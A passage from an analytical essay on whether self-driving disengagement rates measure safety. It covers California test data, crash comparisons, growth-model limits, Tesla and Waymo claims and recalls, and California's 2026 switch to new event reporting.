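Dixit and colleagues found another possible sign of changing trust. In months when the system started more disengagements per mile, drivers also started more of their own, with a correlation of 0.73. Drivers who see the car fail often may become quicker to step in, and if so, they should become slower to do so as failures get rarer. But the correlation covers both Google and Mercedes-Benz, whose disengagement rates differed by a factor of almost 900, so it may largely reflect the difference between the two companies. Better software could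 also have reduced both kinds of disengagement.

Recent research on attention mostly concerns ordinary drivers. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites evidence that long periods of automated driving with little to do make people sleepier and less ready to take over. Its experiment used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to create these conditions. It also warns against judging a takeover by response time alone, since a fast response can come with abrupt braking or a small safety margin. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites evidence that people watch the road less even with simpler driver-assistance systems.

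Safety drivers are trained and paid to stay alert, so the effect on them may be smaller. The research makes a decline in supervision plausible, but it does not estimate how large the decline is in a test fleet. California's reports have never included the number of hazards that safety drivers missed.

### Crashes in the early California records

If the disengagement rate measured danger consistently, companies with more disengagements per mile should also have more accidents per mile. Banerjee and colleagues studied 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents from 12 manufacturers, whose 144 cars had driven 1,116,605 automated miles by November 2016. The disengagement rate fell steeply as cars accumulated miles, with a correlation of −0.87 between the logarithms of the rate and cumulative miles.

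The relationship between disengagements and accidents was much less regular. On average there were 127 disengagements for every accident, but the ratio was 18 for Waymo and 572 for Delphi, a car-parts supplier. Delphi's cars had a disengagement about every 35 miles and Waymo's about every 2,300, a 66-fold difference. Their accident rates differed only by a factor of about two, at one per 19,800 miles for Delphi and one per 42,400 for Waymo.

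Delphi's rate, however, depends on a single accident. Dixit and colleagues list the car as driving itself at the time, but *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) lists it as under manual control.

The total of 42 also looks too high for the mileage. Favarò and colleagues found 26 accidents up to March 2017, including two for Cruise, while Banerjee and colleagues attribute 14 to Cruise alone. Companies file accident reports within ten business days, so Banerjee and colleagues may have included crashes from later in 2017. Cruise drove about 131,000 miles in the year to November 2017, compared with 10,000 in the period Banerjee and colleagues studied. If they combined later crashes with earlier miles, their accident rate for Cruise is far too high. Their most striking result, that human drivers were up to 4,000 times less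 likely to have an accident, comes from that rate.

Favarò and colleagues also report that 62% of the 26 accidents were rear-end collisions and that the test vehicle was not at fault in 22. The car was in automated mode in 16 of the accidents, the safety driver had just taken over in six, and the car was already under manual control in four. The system did not start a disengagement in any of the 26. This record does not match Banerjee and colleagues' description of their 42 accidents as disengagements that led to a collision.

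Favarò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.986 between cumulative accidents and cumulative miles. They had hoped to see the curve level off as the software improved with experience, but saw no sign of this. The high correlation is weak evidence of a constant accident rate, because two running totals that only increase will almost always be strongly correlated. If a fleet had two accidents per 100,000 miles in the first half of a million-mile programme and one per 100,000 in the second, the correlation between the totals would still be about 0.985.

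Comparing two reporting periods is more informative. Favarò and colleagues list nine accidents involving Google cars up to November 2015 and 12 in the following year. In two of the 12, the car was already under manual control, so those two accidents should not count against its automated miles.

| Google | September 2014 – November 2015 | December 2015 – November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated miles | 424,000 | 636,000 |
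| Miles per disengagement | 1,244 | 5,128 |
| Accidents in automated mode or just after a takeover | 9 | 10 |
| Miles per accident | 47,000 | 64,000 |

The disengagement rate fell by 76% and the accident rate by about 26%. With only 19 accidents, the true change in the accident rate is very uncertain. But if that rate had also fallen by 76%, there would be only about a 1% chance of ten or more of the accidents happening in the second period.

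Most of these accidents involved another driver hitting the Google car, often from behind while it was stationary, and better software may do little to prevent that. The cars' own driving could therefore have improved more than the accident record suggests, because the record mainly measures the car's exposure to other people's mistakes.

*Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (2025), a paper on an automated shuttle, summarises a later, larger study by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 California disengagements and 124 crashes. That is about 1,290 disengagements per crash, ten times the ratio in Banerjee and colleagues' data. The companies and years differ, but a ratio that can change this much is a poor basis for estimating crashes from disengagements.

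*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025) uses 290 California crashes from January 2019 to August 2022 and includes whether a disengagement occurred as a possible factor in vehicle damage. This design can show whether crashes with a disengagement tend to be more or less damaging, but not whether disengagements predict crashes, because the data contain no trips that ended safely.

### The case for using the rate

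Zhao and colleagues accept that many disengagements are near misses, and that studying them can expose flaws before anyone gets hurt. The first Google report, as described by Dixit and colleagues, supports this. Google simulated 69 cases in which the driver had initiated a takeover, and found that 13 would have ended in a collision without it. The other 56 were also relevant to safety, for example because the car had to recognise a traffic light or yield to a pedestrian.

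Those 13 takeovers amount to one likely collision per 33,000 miles. Other drivers were at fault in all nine of Google's actual accidents in that period, so the takeovers revealed dangerous errors by the car that were missing from the accident record.

Merkel goes further and considers it "at least plausible" that the disengagement rate tracks preventable accidents, which the automated system could have avoided but which would have happened without a safety driver. The claim therefore concerns *h*. It holds if drivers catch a constant fraction of hazardous events and unnecessary takeovers fall in proportion to those events. For example, if drivers always catch 90% of hazardous events and make two unnecessary takeovers per event, the disengagement rate is 2.9 times the hazard rate, so halving the hazard rate also halves the disengagement rate.

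Merkel also objects to using Favarò and colleagues' accident trend as evidence that the cars had not improved. Safety drivers had probably prevented many accidents by taking over, and takeovers had become much rarer. Some of the remaining accidents were ones that no automated car could reasonably have avoided.

Drivers missing more hazards could reduce takeovers, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for Google's decline in 2016. If the cars had kept producing likely collisions at the earlier rate while drivers caught 76% fewer of them, drivers would have missed about 15 over the next 636,000 miles. Favarò and colleagues list only one accident in that period to which a Google car's automated driving contributed, a collision with a bus. Unless Google's simulations greatly overestimated the danger, most of the decline came from fewer hazardous events or fewer unnecessary takeovers.

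The same check becomes much weaker as cars improve. Suppose a fleet drives 3.35 million miles in a year, as Waymo's did in 2025, and has one hazardous event per million miles. If its drivers caught half of these events instead of nearly all of them, the fleet would have one or two extra crashes, which an analyst could easily mistake for chance.

To test Merkel's claim, a company would need to measure how often its drivers miss hazards. Reviewers could look for hazards in recordings of drives without a takeover. If the drivers had caught 18 hazards and the reviewers found six more, the drivers would have caught an estimated 18/24, or 75%. The true fraction would probably be lower, because the reviewers would miss some hazards too.

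The company would have to repeat this as the software changed. About 30 hazardous events in each period would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60% in the share that drivers catch. At 10 events per 100,000 miles, that means reviewing about 300,000 miles of driving each time. Staged hazards on a closed track would be cheaper, but drivers who expect a test may be unusually alert.

A more direct test would compare a company's disengagement rate before it removes its safety drivers with its rate of preventable crashes afterwards. The software and roads would need to be nearly the same in both periods, and the company would have to publish both rates for several cities or software versions. Merkel says the link between disengagements and accidents needs much more study.

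### When people judge companies by the rate

A company can improve its disengagement rate by improving its software or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. In the early invented case, waiting longer might reduce unnecessary takeovers from 20 to 5 per 100,000 miles and the fraction of hazards caught from 90% to 80%. The company would then report 13 disengagements instead of 29, a 55% improvement, even though the software was unchanged and the number of missed hazards rose from one to two.

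Merkel thinks a mandatory disengagement threshold based on companies' own counts would be risky because it might tempt them to tell drivers not to disengage in marginal situations, or to change the software so that it hands over control less often. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that using the rate as a safety indicator encourages companies to improve the rate rather than safety.

Drivers may feel pressure to avoid disengagements even if no one tells them to. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by their disengagements creates an "odd incentive", because drivers might hesitate over whether to act. A company could also lower its reported count by classifying more takeovers as routine. Banerjee and colleagues note that companies can interpret "failure" and "safe operation" differently, and that regulators would find it hard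 to detect underreporting.

These studies lack evidence that companies have discouraged necessary takeovers. Dixit and colleagues report that in the first reporting period, companies wanted to collect as much data as they safely could and told drivers to take control whenever they felt it necessary, even for comfort. The incentive to discourage takeovers grows when investors, customers or regulators judge companies by the published rate.

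By 2020 the leading companies were publicly rejecting disengagements as a measure of a system's capability or readiness. Waymo, which had cited its disengagement report as a sign of progress three years earlier, said the figure gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it "a myth" that disengagements meaningfully indicate whether a car is ready for commercial use. He suggested that companies and regulators review large amounts of raw video to understand why disengagements happen.

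These companies had an interest in avoiding public comparisons, but Waymo and Cruise had both just reported improved averages, so they were not trying to explain away a bad year. Cruise's average had more than doubled to 12,221 miles per disengagement. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid and others seemed disingenuous, because the companies were not explaining the circumstances of each disengagement well enough.

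### Tesla's claims in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's recent public statements show how easily people can confuse the rate of interventions with safety. According to a critic quoted in Fortune (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "we're having a hard time finding disengagements". The same article cites a crowd-sourced tracker in which owners using a version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reported a critical disengagement about every 340 miles.

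Neither statement provides a reliable hazard rate. Musk gives no number of miles, and the tracker depends on owners who volunteer their data. These owners may drive on different roads from Tesla's own fleet and may disagree about which takeovers are critical.

A separate Fortune article (2025) reports that Tesla's robotaxi service logged only 7,000 driverless miles in its first four weeks. At the tracker's rate, the fleet would have had about 21 critical events. Even if none of them would have caused a crash, 7,000 miles are only enough to claim with 95% confidence that events that would cause a crash happen less than once every 2,300 miles.

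In April 2026 an analyst asked Tesla how it decided that its robotaxis were safe enough for new cities, and what its miles per intervention, accident and fatality were. According to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, replied that the company tracks basically all of these measures. He said Tesla also simulates what would have happened after each intervention and uses the results when deciding whether to expand. He gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check how many interventions Tesla judged harmless or whether its test drivers missed any hazards.

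On the same call, Elluswamy said the robotaxis had had "zero incidents", although he was answering an investor's question that referred to recent incident filings with the US road-safety regulator. By July, he was claiming "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

This claim is about outcomes, so it avoids the problem of separating necessary from unnecessary takeovers. But 380,000 miles is a short distance. Favarò and colleagues put the average for conventional US vehicles at about 500,000 miles per crash in 2015. If "notable" covers the same kinds of crash, a car with that average crash rate would have a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one, and a car with three times that rate would have a 10% chance.

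Individual owners now also treat driving without interventions as an achievement. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports on a man who says his Model 3 drove itself for 20,000 miles. An owner trying to extend such a record has a reason not to take over in a doubtful situation.

Long runs like this can also happen by chance when many people use the software. In April 2026, Tesla had nearly 1.3 million paying Full Self-Driving customers. If each of them drove 20,000 miles in a car that needed an intervention every 2,000 miles on average, about 59 would finish without needing an intervention.

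## Why a trend says least about the newest software

Even if a company's log contained every hazardous event and no unnecessary takeovers, a growth curve fitted to it would be weak support for a safety claim. The cars are running the newest software, but almost all the data come from older versions. Fatal crashes are also so rare that almost no amount of test driving can show how often they happen.

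### One bad update

The rate of hazardous events can fall even when several updates make the car worse. If 17 of 20 updates each cut the rate by a fifth and the other three each raise it by half, the rate still falls by 92%. Judging by that record, the next update has about a 15% chance of making the car worse, and nobody can tell from the trend whether it will.

Zhao and colleagues therefore consider extrapolated trends untrustworthy for safety decisions. Judging current safety requires a forecast made after the latest change, and that change may have greatly increased the failure rate. A growth model's forecast cannot reflect such an increase until the next failure comes surprisingly early.

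Suppose an update triples the invented car's event rate after 3.9 million miles, when the curve puts it at 20,000 miles per event. The next 5,000 miles should bring 0.75 events on average, so the chance of seeing none is $e^{-0.75}$, or 47%. If the update had not changed the rate, the chance would be 78%. An assessor who initially saw a 15% chance that the rate had tripled would still see a 10% chance after 5,000 miles without an event. The growth curve would show a slight improvement, to 20,025 miles per event, because the Musa–Okumoto model assumes that the event rate falls with every mile driven.

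Over 100,000 miles, the tripled rate would produce about 15 events, while the curve predicts five. An alarm like the one in the test plan would detect this, but an analyst who only refits the curve could miss it. The maximum likelihood fit combines the 15 new events with 738 old ones, so the estimate drops only from 20,500 to about 20,000 miles per event, when the true figure is about 6,700.

The delay is much longer for rarer events. This table shows how far a fleet must drive after a bad update to have a 95% chance of at least one event. The event rates are invented. The fleet of 55 comes from the test plan, and the last column uses the pace at which Waymo's driverless cars were adding miles in Los Angeles and the Bay Area in early 2026.

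| Event | Rate before | Rate after | Miles needed | Fleet of 55 | Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | 1 in 20,000 miles | 3 in 20,000 | 20,000 | 2 days | 1.5 hours |
| Serious crash | 1 in 2 million | 3 in 2 million | 2 million | 8 months | 6 days |
| Fatal crash | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years | 3 months |

In the last row, the fleet has a 90% chance of driving its first million miles after the update without a fatal crash, even though the update has made such crashes ten times as likely. The operator of a large fleet discovers the increase sooner, but only after people have died.

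### Retrained driving software

An update can make any program worse, but Zhao and colleagues expect this to be a greater problem for self-driving cars because so much of their software relies on machine learning. An engineer who corrects a conventional program changes particular lines and can trace which functions use them. Retraining a neural network adjusts many numerical weights together, and an engineer usually can't check any one of them against a requirement. New training examples of cyclists in rain might also change how the network classifies a pushchair in sunshine. Replaying a library of old situations before each release will catch some of these changes, but only in the situations it includes.

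Retraining the main driving software can also make a safety subsystem less effective. The subsystem is a simpler, separately verified part of the vehicle that brings it to a safe state when the main software fails, and how well it works depends on the types of failure it faces. Suppose it handles 99% of one type of failure and 50% of another. Before retraining, the driving software produces 100 failures of the easier type and one of the harder type per million miles, and the subsystem fails to handle 1.5 of them on average. After retraining, the software produces 20 of the easier type and five of the harder type over the same distance. Total failures have fallen by about 75%, but the average number that the subsystem fails to handle has risen to 2.7.

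Zhao and colleagues say extrapolation might become acceptable if a company had a sound empirical argument that every update reduces hazardous failures. Nobody has yet produced such an argument, and they think it may be infeasible. They suggest it might help to restrict the training process, run accelerated simulations before each release, and use libraries of regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

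A good record of past updates is not enough by itself to show that the newest one is safe. After 30 harmless updates in a row, a statistician can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one update in ten is harmful. Lowering that bound to one in a hundred takes about 300 harmless updates in a row. The company would also have to know that each update was harmless, and it could take years to establish that a single update had not increased fatal crashes.

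### Updates in recall filings

Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned a software update that introduced a new hazard. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo described the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

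Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way and moved it on. The fault came from the interaction between an old feature and a new prediction method, so testing either alone could easily have missed it.

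Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event happened on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. By then its cars had received 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. Crash counts would therefore not have revealed the problem, which Waymo found by monitoring a particular behaviour. The same release may have made other driving safer, so the case does not show that the overall hazard rate rose.

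The fix may not have worked either. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Other filings, such as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, are harder to interpret. That report covers 332 Zoox vehicles that sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. It applies to software used between 13 March and 18 December 2025. The start date is consistent with a March release introducing the fault, but does not establish that there was such a release.

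In another case, updates removed a hazard before the company had formally identified it. Avride, which tests its cars with safety drivers, had software that could steer a car into an adjacent lane without enough room, sometimes too suddenly for the driver to prevent a collision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), three updates released between January and March 2026 resolved the problem. Avride identified the defect only in August, after NHTSA had asked about 21 incidents and the company had reviewed them alongside disengagement data and near-miss records. Disengagement logs can therefore help engineers diagnose a fault, but engineers may need months to work out what an update did.

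### New roads and the freeway ban

A car can also meet a new hazard without any change to its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. A disengagement trend measured in dry months or on slow streets would contain no information about this failure.

California's freeway ban of November 2026 came after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, a problem that had already led to a recall that summer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards,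 had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation, with production dates from March 2022 to May 2026. Because those dates span more than four years, greater exposure is a more likely explanation than one bad release. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven on the state's freeways for years before the company began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. The public service probably brought many more freeway miles, and therefore more construction zones, which could have exposed a weakness that had been in the software for years.

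Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. With the update, the vehicles recognised construction zones better and slowed down when they might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

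Kelety reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November because earlier corrective measures had not stopped the incursions.

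The ban is therefore better evidence that a fix can fail than that an update can introduce a hazard. The fix was for a kind of driving that the company had recently opened to the public. The spring filing describes 13 entries over 38 days, and the autumn recall describes 11 over 40 days. Without the freeway mileage for both periods, outsiders cannot tell whether the June update reduced the rate.

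The spring events also happened on only three days. A Poisson process assumes that events are independent, but cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure. This clustering makes long periods without events more likely. If the events in the earlier example always came in groups of four, the chance of seeing none in the 5,000 miles after the bad update would be 83% instead of 47%.

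Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets but still tests on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. The company says it is working with the DMV to resume the service. Waymo was still developing a remedy when Claims Journal reported on the autumn recall.

Potter notes that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if correct, this claim is compatible with the DMV's decision, because a low average crash rate over all driving can hide a serious weakness in one setting. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

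### How rare fatal crashes are

Suppose now that the company stops updating its software and never changes its routes. The latest-change problem disappears, but fatal crashes are still too rare to measure quickly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatality to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The figures, as Zhao and colleagues give them, start from a US rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence, the distance is

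$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single fatality during that time would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Zhao and colleagues add that the fatality might require a redesign that made the earlier data obsolete.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 come close to 275 million, but they cover many software versions. The release that caused the school-bus problem was in broad use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars in Los Angeles and the Bay Area would drive about 16 million miles in seven weeks. Even with no fatality in that distance, the 95% upper bound on the fatality rate would be about 18 times the human rate. Including Waymo's other cities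 might roughly halve the bound.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain the general difficulty. Suppose an assessor begins with no reason to prefer one failure rate over another, and the system runs for a distance $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it will survive a further distance *t* is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

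After a million miles without a failure, the assessor can therefore be only 50% confident of another million without one. To be 95% confident, the assessor would need the fleet to have already driven 19 million failure-free miles. Driving alone supports high confidence only over distances much shorter than those already covered, but a company usually wants to put many cars on the road after testing a few.

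Growth models do not remove this limit. On its Musa–Okumoto curve, the invented car would have to drive some 18 billion miles before disengagements became as rare as fatalities in human driving, at one per 92 million miles. That is about 67 times the distance in the RAND calculation, and would take nearly 160 years at the Waymo pace used above. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) similarly found that growth models did not overcome the need for excessive amounts of testing for life-critical software in general.

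### What earlier versions can contribute

Merkel proposes growth models as an alternative to RAND-style calculations, which assume that a company tests one frozen version of the software. Such a test takes an infeasible distance, and the company would have to start again each time it fixed a fault. A growth model uses the failures of all earlier versions to estimate the current failure rate, so the company can keep improving the car while it collects evidence.

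For frequent events, the growth model has the advantage of giving a narrower range than the newest version's data alone. After 3.9 million miles, its 95% range for the invented car is about 18,100 to 22,100 miles per event. If the newest version has been on the road for a month, the fleet of 55 cars has driven about 240,000 miles with it and had about 12 events. That month's data alone gives a 95% range of 11,500 to 38,700 miles per event.

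The narrower range assumes that the newest version lies on the curve. If the update tripled the event rate, the true figure would be about 6,700 miles per event, far outside the growth model's range, and the month would bring about 36 events instead of 12. A range calculated from those events alone would be roughly 4,800 to 9,500 miles, which includes the true figure. Merkel's approach makes an estimate more precise when updates follow the past pattern, but it does not guard against an update that breaks the pattern. Combining evidence across versions therefore requires a separate argument about how the newest version compares with the rest.

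The approach helps even less with fatal crashes, because fitting a growth model requires observed failures. If no version has had a fatal crash, the best-fitting rate is zero and there is no trend to extrapolate.

An analyst could fit the model to more frequent hazardous events and estimate what fraction of them would be fatal. If that fraction were one in a thousand, the invented car would match the human fatality rate at about 92,000 miles per event, which the curve reaches after about 18 million miles instead of 18 billion. But the company would have to measure the fraction and show that it had not changed with the latest update. Retraining that removed many minor failures and added a few severe ones could raise the fatality rate even as the number of events kept falling.

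## Counting hazardous events and crashes instead

A trend can tell us about safety only if it tracks hazardous events. To get a count of those events over time from a disengagement log, an analyst has to remove the takeovers that prevented nothing and add the hazards that nobody caught.

Suppose a fleet has 40 disengagements in 500,000 miles, and a review finds that 28 were unnecessary. The other 12 were hazardous events that the drivers or the car's monitoring caught. If an audit of ordinary driving suggests that they catch 75% of such events, the fleet had about 16 in total, or one every 31,000 miles. If they catch only half, the fleet had about 24. The analyst has to repeat the review and the audit for each period.

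### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Companies can check whether a takeover was necessary by replaying the recording in a simulator and letting the driving software continue from the moment the safety driver took control. If the simulated car hits something, engineers grade the crash by the injuries it would probably cause, using details such as impact speed and angle.

Small errors in estimating when the software would have braked can change whether a takeover is judged necessary. Suppose a car is travelling at 27 mph when a van blocks its lane 20 metres ahead, and the driver takes over. If the software would have begun braking at 6 m/s² after half a second, the car would have stopped about two metres short of the van, and the takeover was unnecessary. With a delay of a full second, the car would have hit the van at about 16 mph.

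The recording also shows only how other people reacted after the safety driver stepped in. If the car had kept approaching, the van driver might have stopped or might not have looked. Engineers have to model such reactions, and the number of hazardous events they count depends on the model. For example, if 100 takeovers leave the simulated car on a collision course, a model in which other road users avoid 70 of the crashes gives 30 hazardous events, while one in which they avoid only 50 gives 50.

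Schwall and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported the results of such replays for more than 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all driven in 2019 with a safety driver. They counted 47 contacts, however slight, 18 of them real and 29 simulated. That is one contact every 130,000 miles, or one every 340,000 counting only the real ones. The simulated count depends on Waymo's models of how human drivers try to avoid a collision.

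Eight of the 47 contacts set off an airbag or would have been expected to. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. If the simulations are right, 6.1 million miles without a crash that severe implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one in 2 million miles. Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user, so many of them may provide little evidence about errors in Waymo's own driving.

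The most direct way to validate these predictions is to remove the safety driver and see whether crashes happen as often as they did in the replays. The Phoenix data included 65,000 driverless miles, enough to expect only about half a contact. In later records, Jäger and colleagues counted 21 crashes in 1.24 million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco, or one every 59,000 miles, which is more than twice the Phoenix rate. The simulations may have missed some crashes, but the comparison is rough because the city and the software were also different. A better validation would use the same streets and nearly the same software before and after removing the driver.

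Even accurate replays yield few events for fitting a growth model. With 47 events, an analyst could only just detect a 50% drop in the event rate between the first and second halves of the driving. Replays that start from takeovers also miss hazards that nobody noticed, so the company still has to audit ordinary driving.

### California's new measures

In April 2026, California dropped disengagement reports and required reports of other events instead. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It had accepted the industry's argument that drivers often switch off the automated mode for routine or discretionary reasons that need not indicate a failure.

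This reasoning fits the department's broad description of the old requirement better than it fits the legal text, which did not require companies to report routine takeovers. Two months earlier, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) had described disengagements more narrowly, as cases where the safety driver took control "due to a technology failure or other concern". If companies were reporting too much, the department could have clarified the definition and continued the data series.

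California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites only comments in favour of the change, from commenters who wanted to avoid burdensome overreporting of deactivations unrelated to safety. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, objected to disengagement and braking reports, particularly for testing outside California. Some public bodies wanted more data of other kinds. For example, SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, asked for monthly figures on how quickly emergency workers reach a company's remote staff, because the rules set a 30-second standard without requiring regular data on whether companies meet it.

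The table compares the new event counts as possible inputs to a growth model.

| Event | Driving covered | Who or what decides that it counts | Influence of the safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Tests with a safety driver; Level 3 service | The company, by judging whether a malfunction led to the takeover | Large: a test failure counts only if the driver takes over |
| Immobilisation | Driverless tests and service | A fairly factual definition | None, but remote staff can prevent it |
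| Hard braking | Tests with and without a safety driver | Numerical thresholds | Some: an early takeover can prevent it |
| Crash | Tests and service | Federal reporting criteria | Large in supervised tests, none in driverless driving |

California's DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". Companies must report every takeover in response to such a failure, even if their simulations predict that the car would have been safe without the takeover.

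The definition may still exclude some of the most important takeovers. For example, a safety driver might brake because the car isn't slowing enough for a van. If every component was working as designed, the company might decide there was no malfunction, even though the car would have crashed. The old rule covered this takeover because it was needed for safety. The California DMV might reject such a narrow reading, since its *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists other road users' actions and construction as causes, as well as software and hardware problems.

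System failures should be no more frequent than the old disengagements, and probably rarer. At Waymo's 2025 disengagement rate, that means at most about five per 100,000 miles. The form gives the time and place of each failure but doesn't identify the software version or the vehicle, so an analyst could fit a growth curve to the counts but could not directly compare failure rates before and after an update.

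Hard braking has a more objective definition. Companies must report an event if all of these conditions apply:

- The automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.
- The braking reduces the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, or 6.7 mph.
- The speed limit is at least 35 mph.

Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake somewhat harder or longer than that minimum for the event to count. Emergency braking on a 25 mph street never counts. According to the California DMV, unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and the thresholds are meant to exclude harmless manoeuvres.

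The reports include the distance to the object and the closing speed, which can help an analyst judge whether the braking was necessary. If an object is 12 metres away and the gap is closing at 8 metres per second, the car needs to brake at about 2.7 m/s² to avoid it, assuming the object keeps the same speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² is braking more than twice as hard as necessary. Companies must also report whether the system recognised any object, which helps to identify braking for no apparent reason.

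A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake. If one car brakes hard for all ten pedestrians who step in front of it and another detects and brakes hard for only eight, the more dangerous car has fewer braking events. A growth model fitted to those events could show improvement when perception has become worse. Hard braking is probably much more frequent than crashes, which would make it useful for detecting changes, but engineers would have to investigate what caused each change.

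An immobilisation happens when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. The count is useful for planning recovery crews. It is less useful as a measure of crash risk, because stopping can be the safest response to a situation the software can't interpret. A company could reduce immobilisations by programming its cars to continue more often in doubtful situations, or by hiring more remote assistants, since a stop doesn't count if their advice gets the car moving again.

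Companies must record whether several of their cars became immobilised within 50 metres of each other at the same time. An analyst can then treat ten cars stranded by one network fault as one cluster rather than ten independent failures.

Mileage is the denominator for the rates of all these events. Companies now report each test vehicle's automated miles every month, separately for driving with and without a safety driver. The rules also extend mileage reporting to commercial service, which the disengagement series did not cover. Most of the new reporting requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect, so by December 2026 there can be only a few months of data.

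### What 50,000 miles can show

If a light vehicle has no event of some kind in the 50,000 miles that California requires in each test phase, first with a safety driver and then without one, the 95% upper bound on its rate is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{50{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{16{,}700\text{ miles}}$$

With one event, the bound rises to about one in 10,500 miles. But the rule sets no maximum number of events and doesn't require the car to drive all the miles on the same software version. A car could complete the distance with many failures, or after driving only a few hundred miles on its final update.

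A record of 50,000 miles without a crash would be enough to address minor crashes. In the benchmark that Jäger and colleagues used, human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had one crash of any severity every 15,414 miles. A driverless car with that record would have an upper bound on its crash rate slightly below the human rate. In the supervised phase, the same result would describe the car and its safety driver together.

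Driving 50,000 miles provides less evidence about more serious crashes. The ride-hail drivers had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. A car three times as likely to have such a crash would have a 17% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. A car with 100 times the human fatality rate in the RAND calculation would have about a 95% chance of driving that far without a death.

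California DMV says it based the mileage requirement on testing data from companies that had already received driverless permits, and that it will also consider the safety case and operational data. It did not derive the requirement from a maximum acceptable crash rate. Waabi called fixed mileage minimums an imperfect safety measure and wanted validated virtual testing to count towards them, but the department kept the road-mile requirement. Covington, a law firm, points out that a deployment permit depends on the car posing no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. There is therefore no official crash rate to compare with the bound of one in 16,700 miles.

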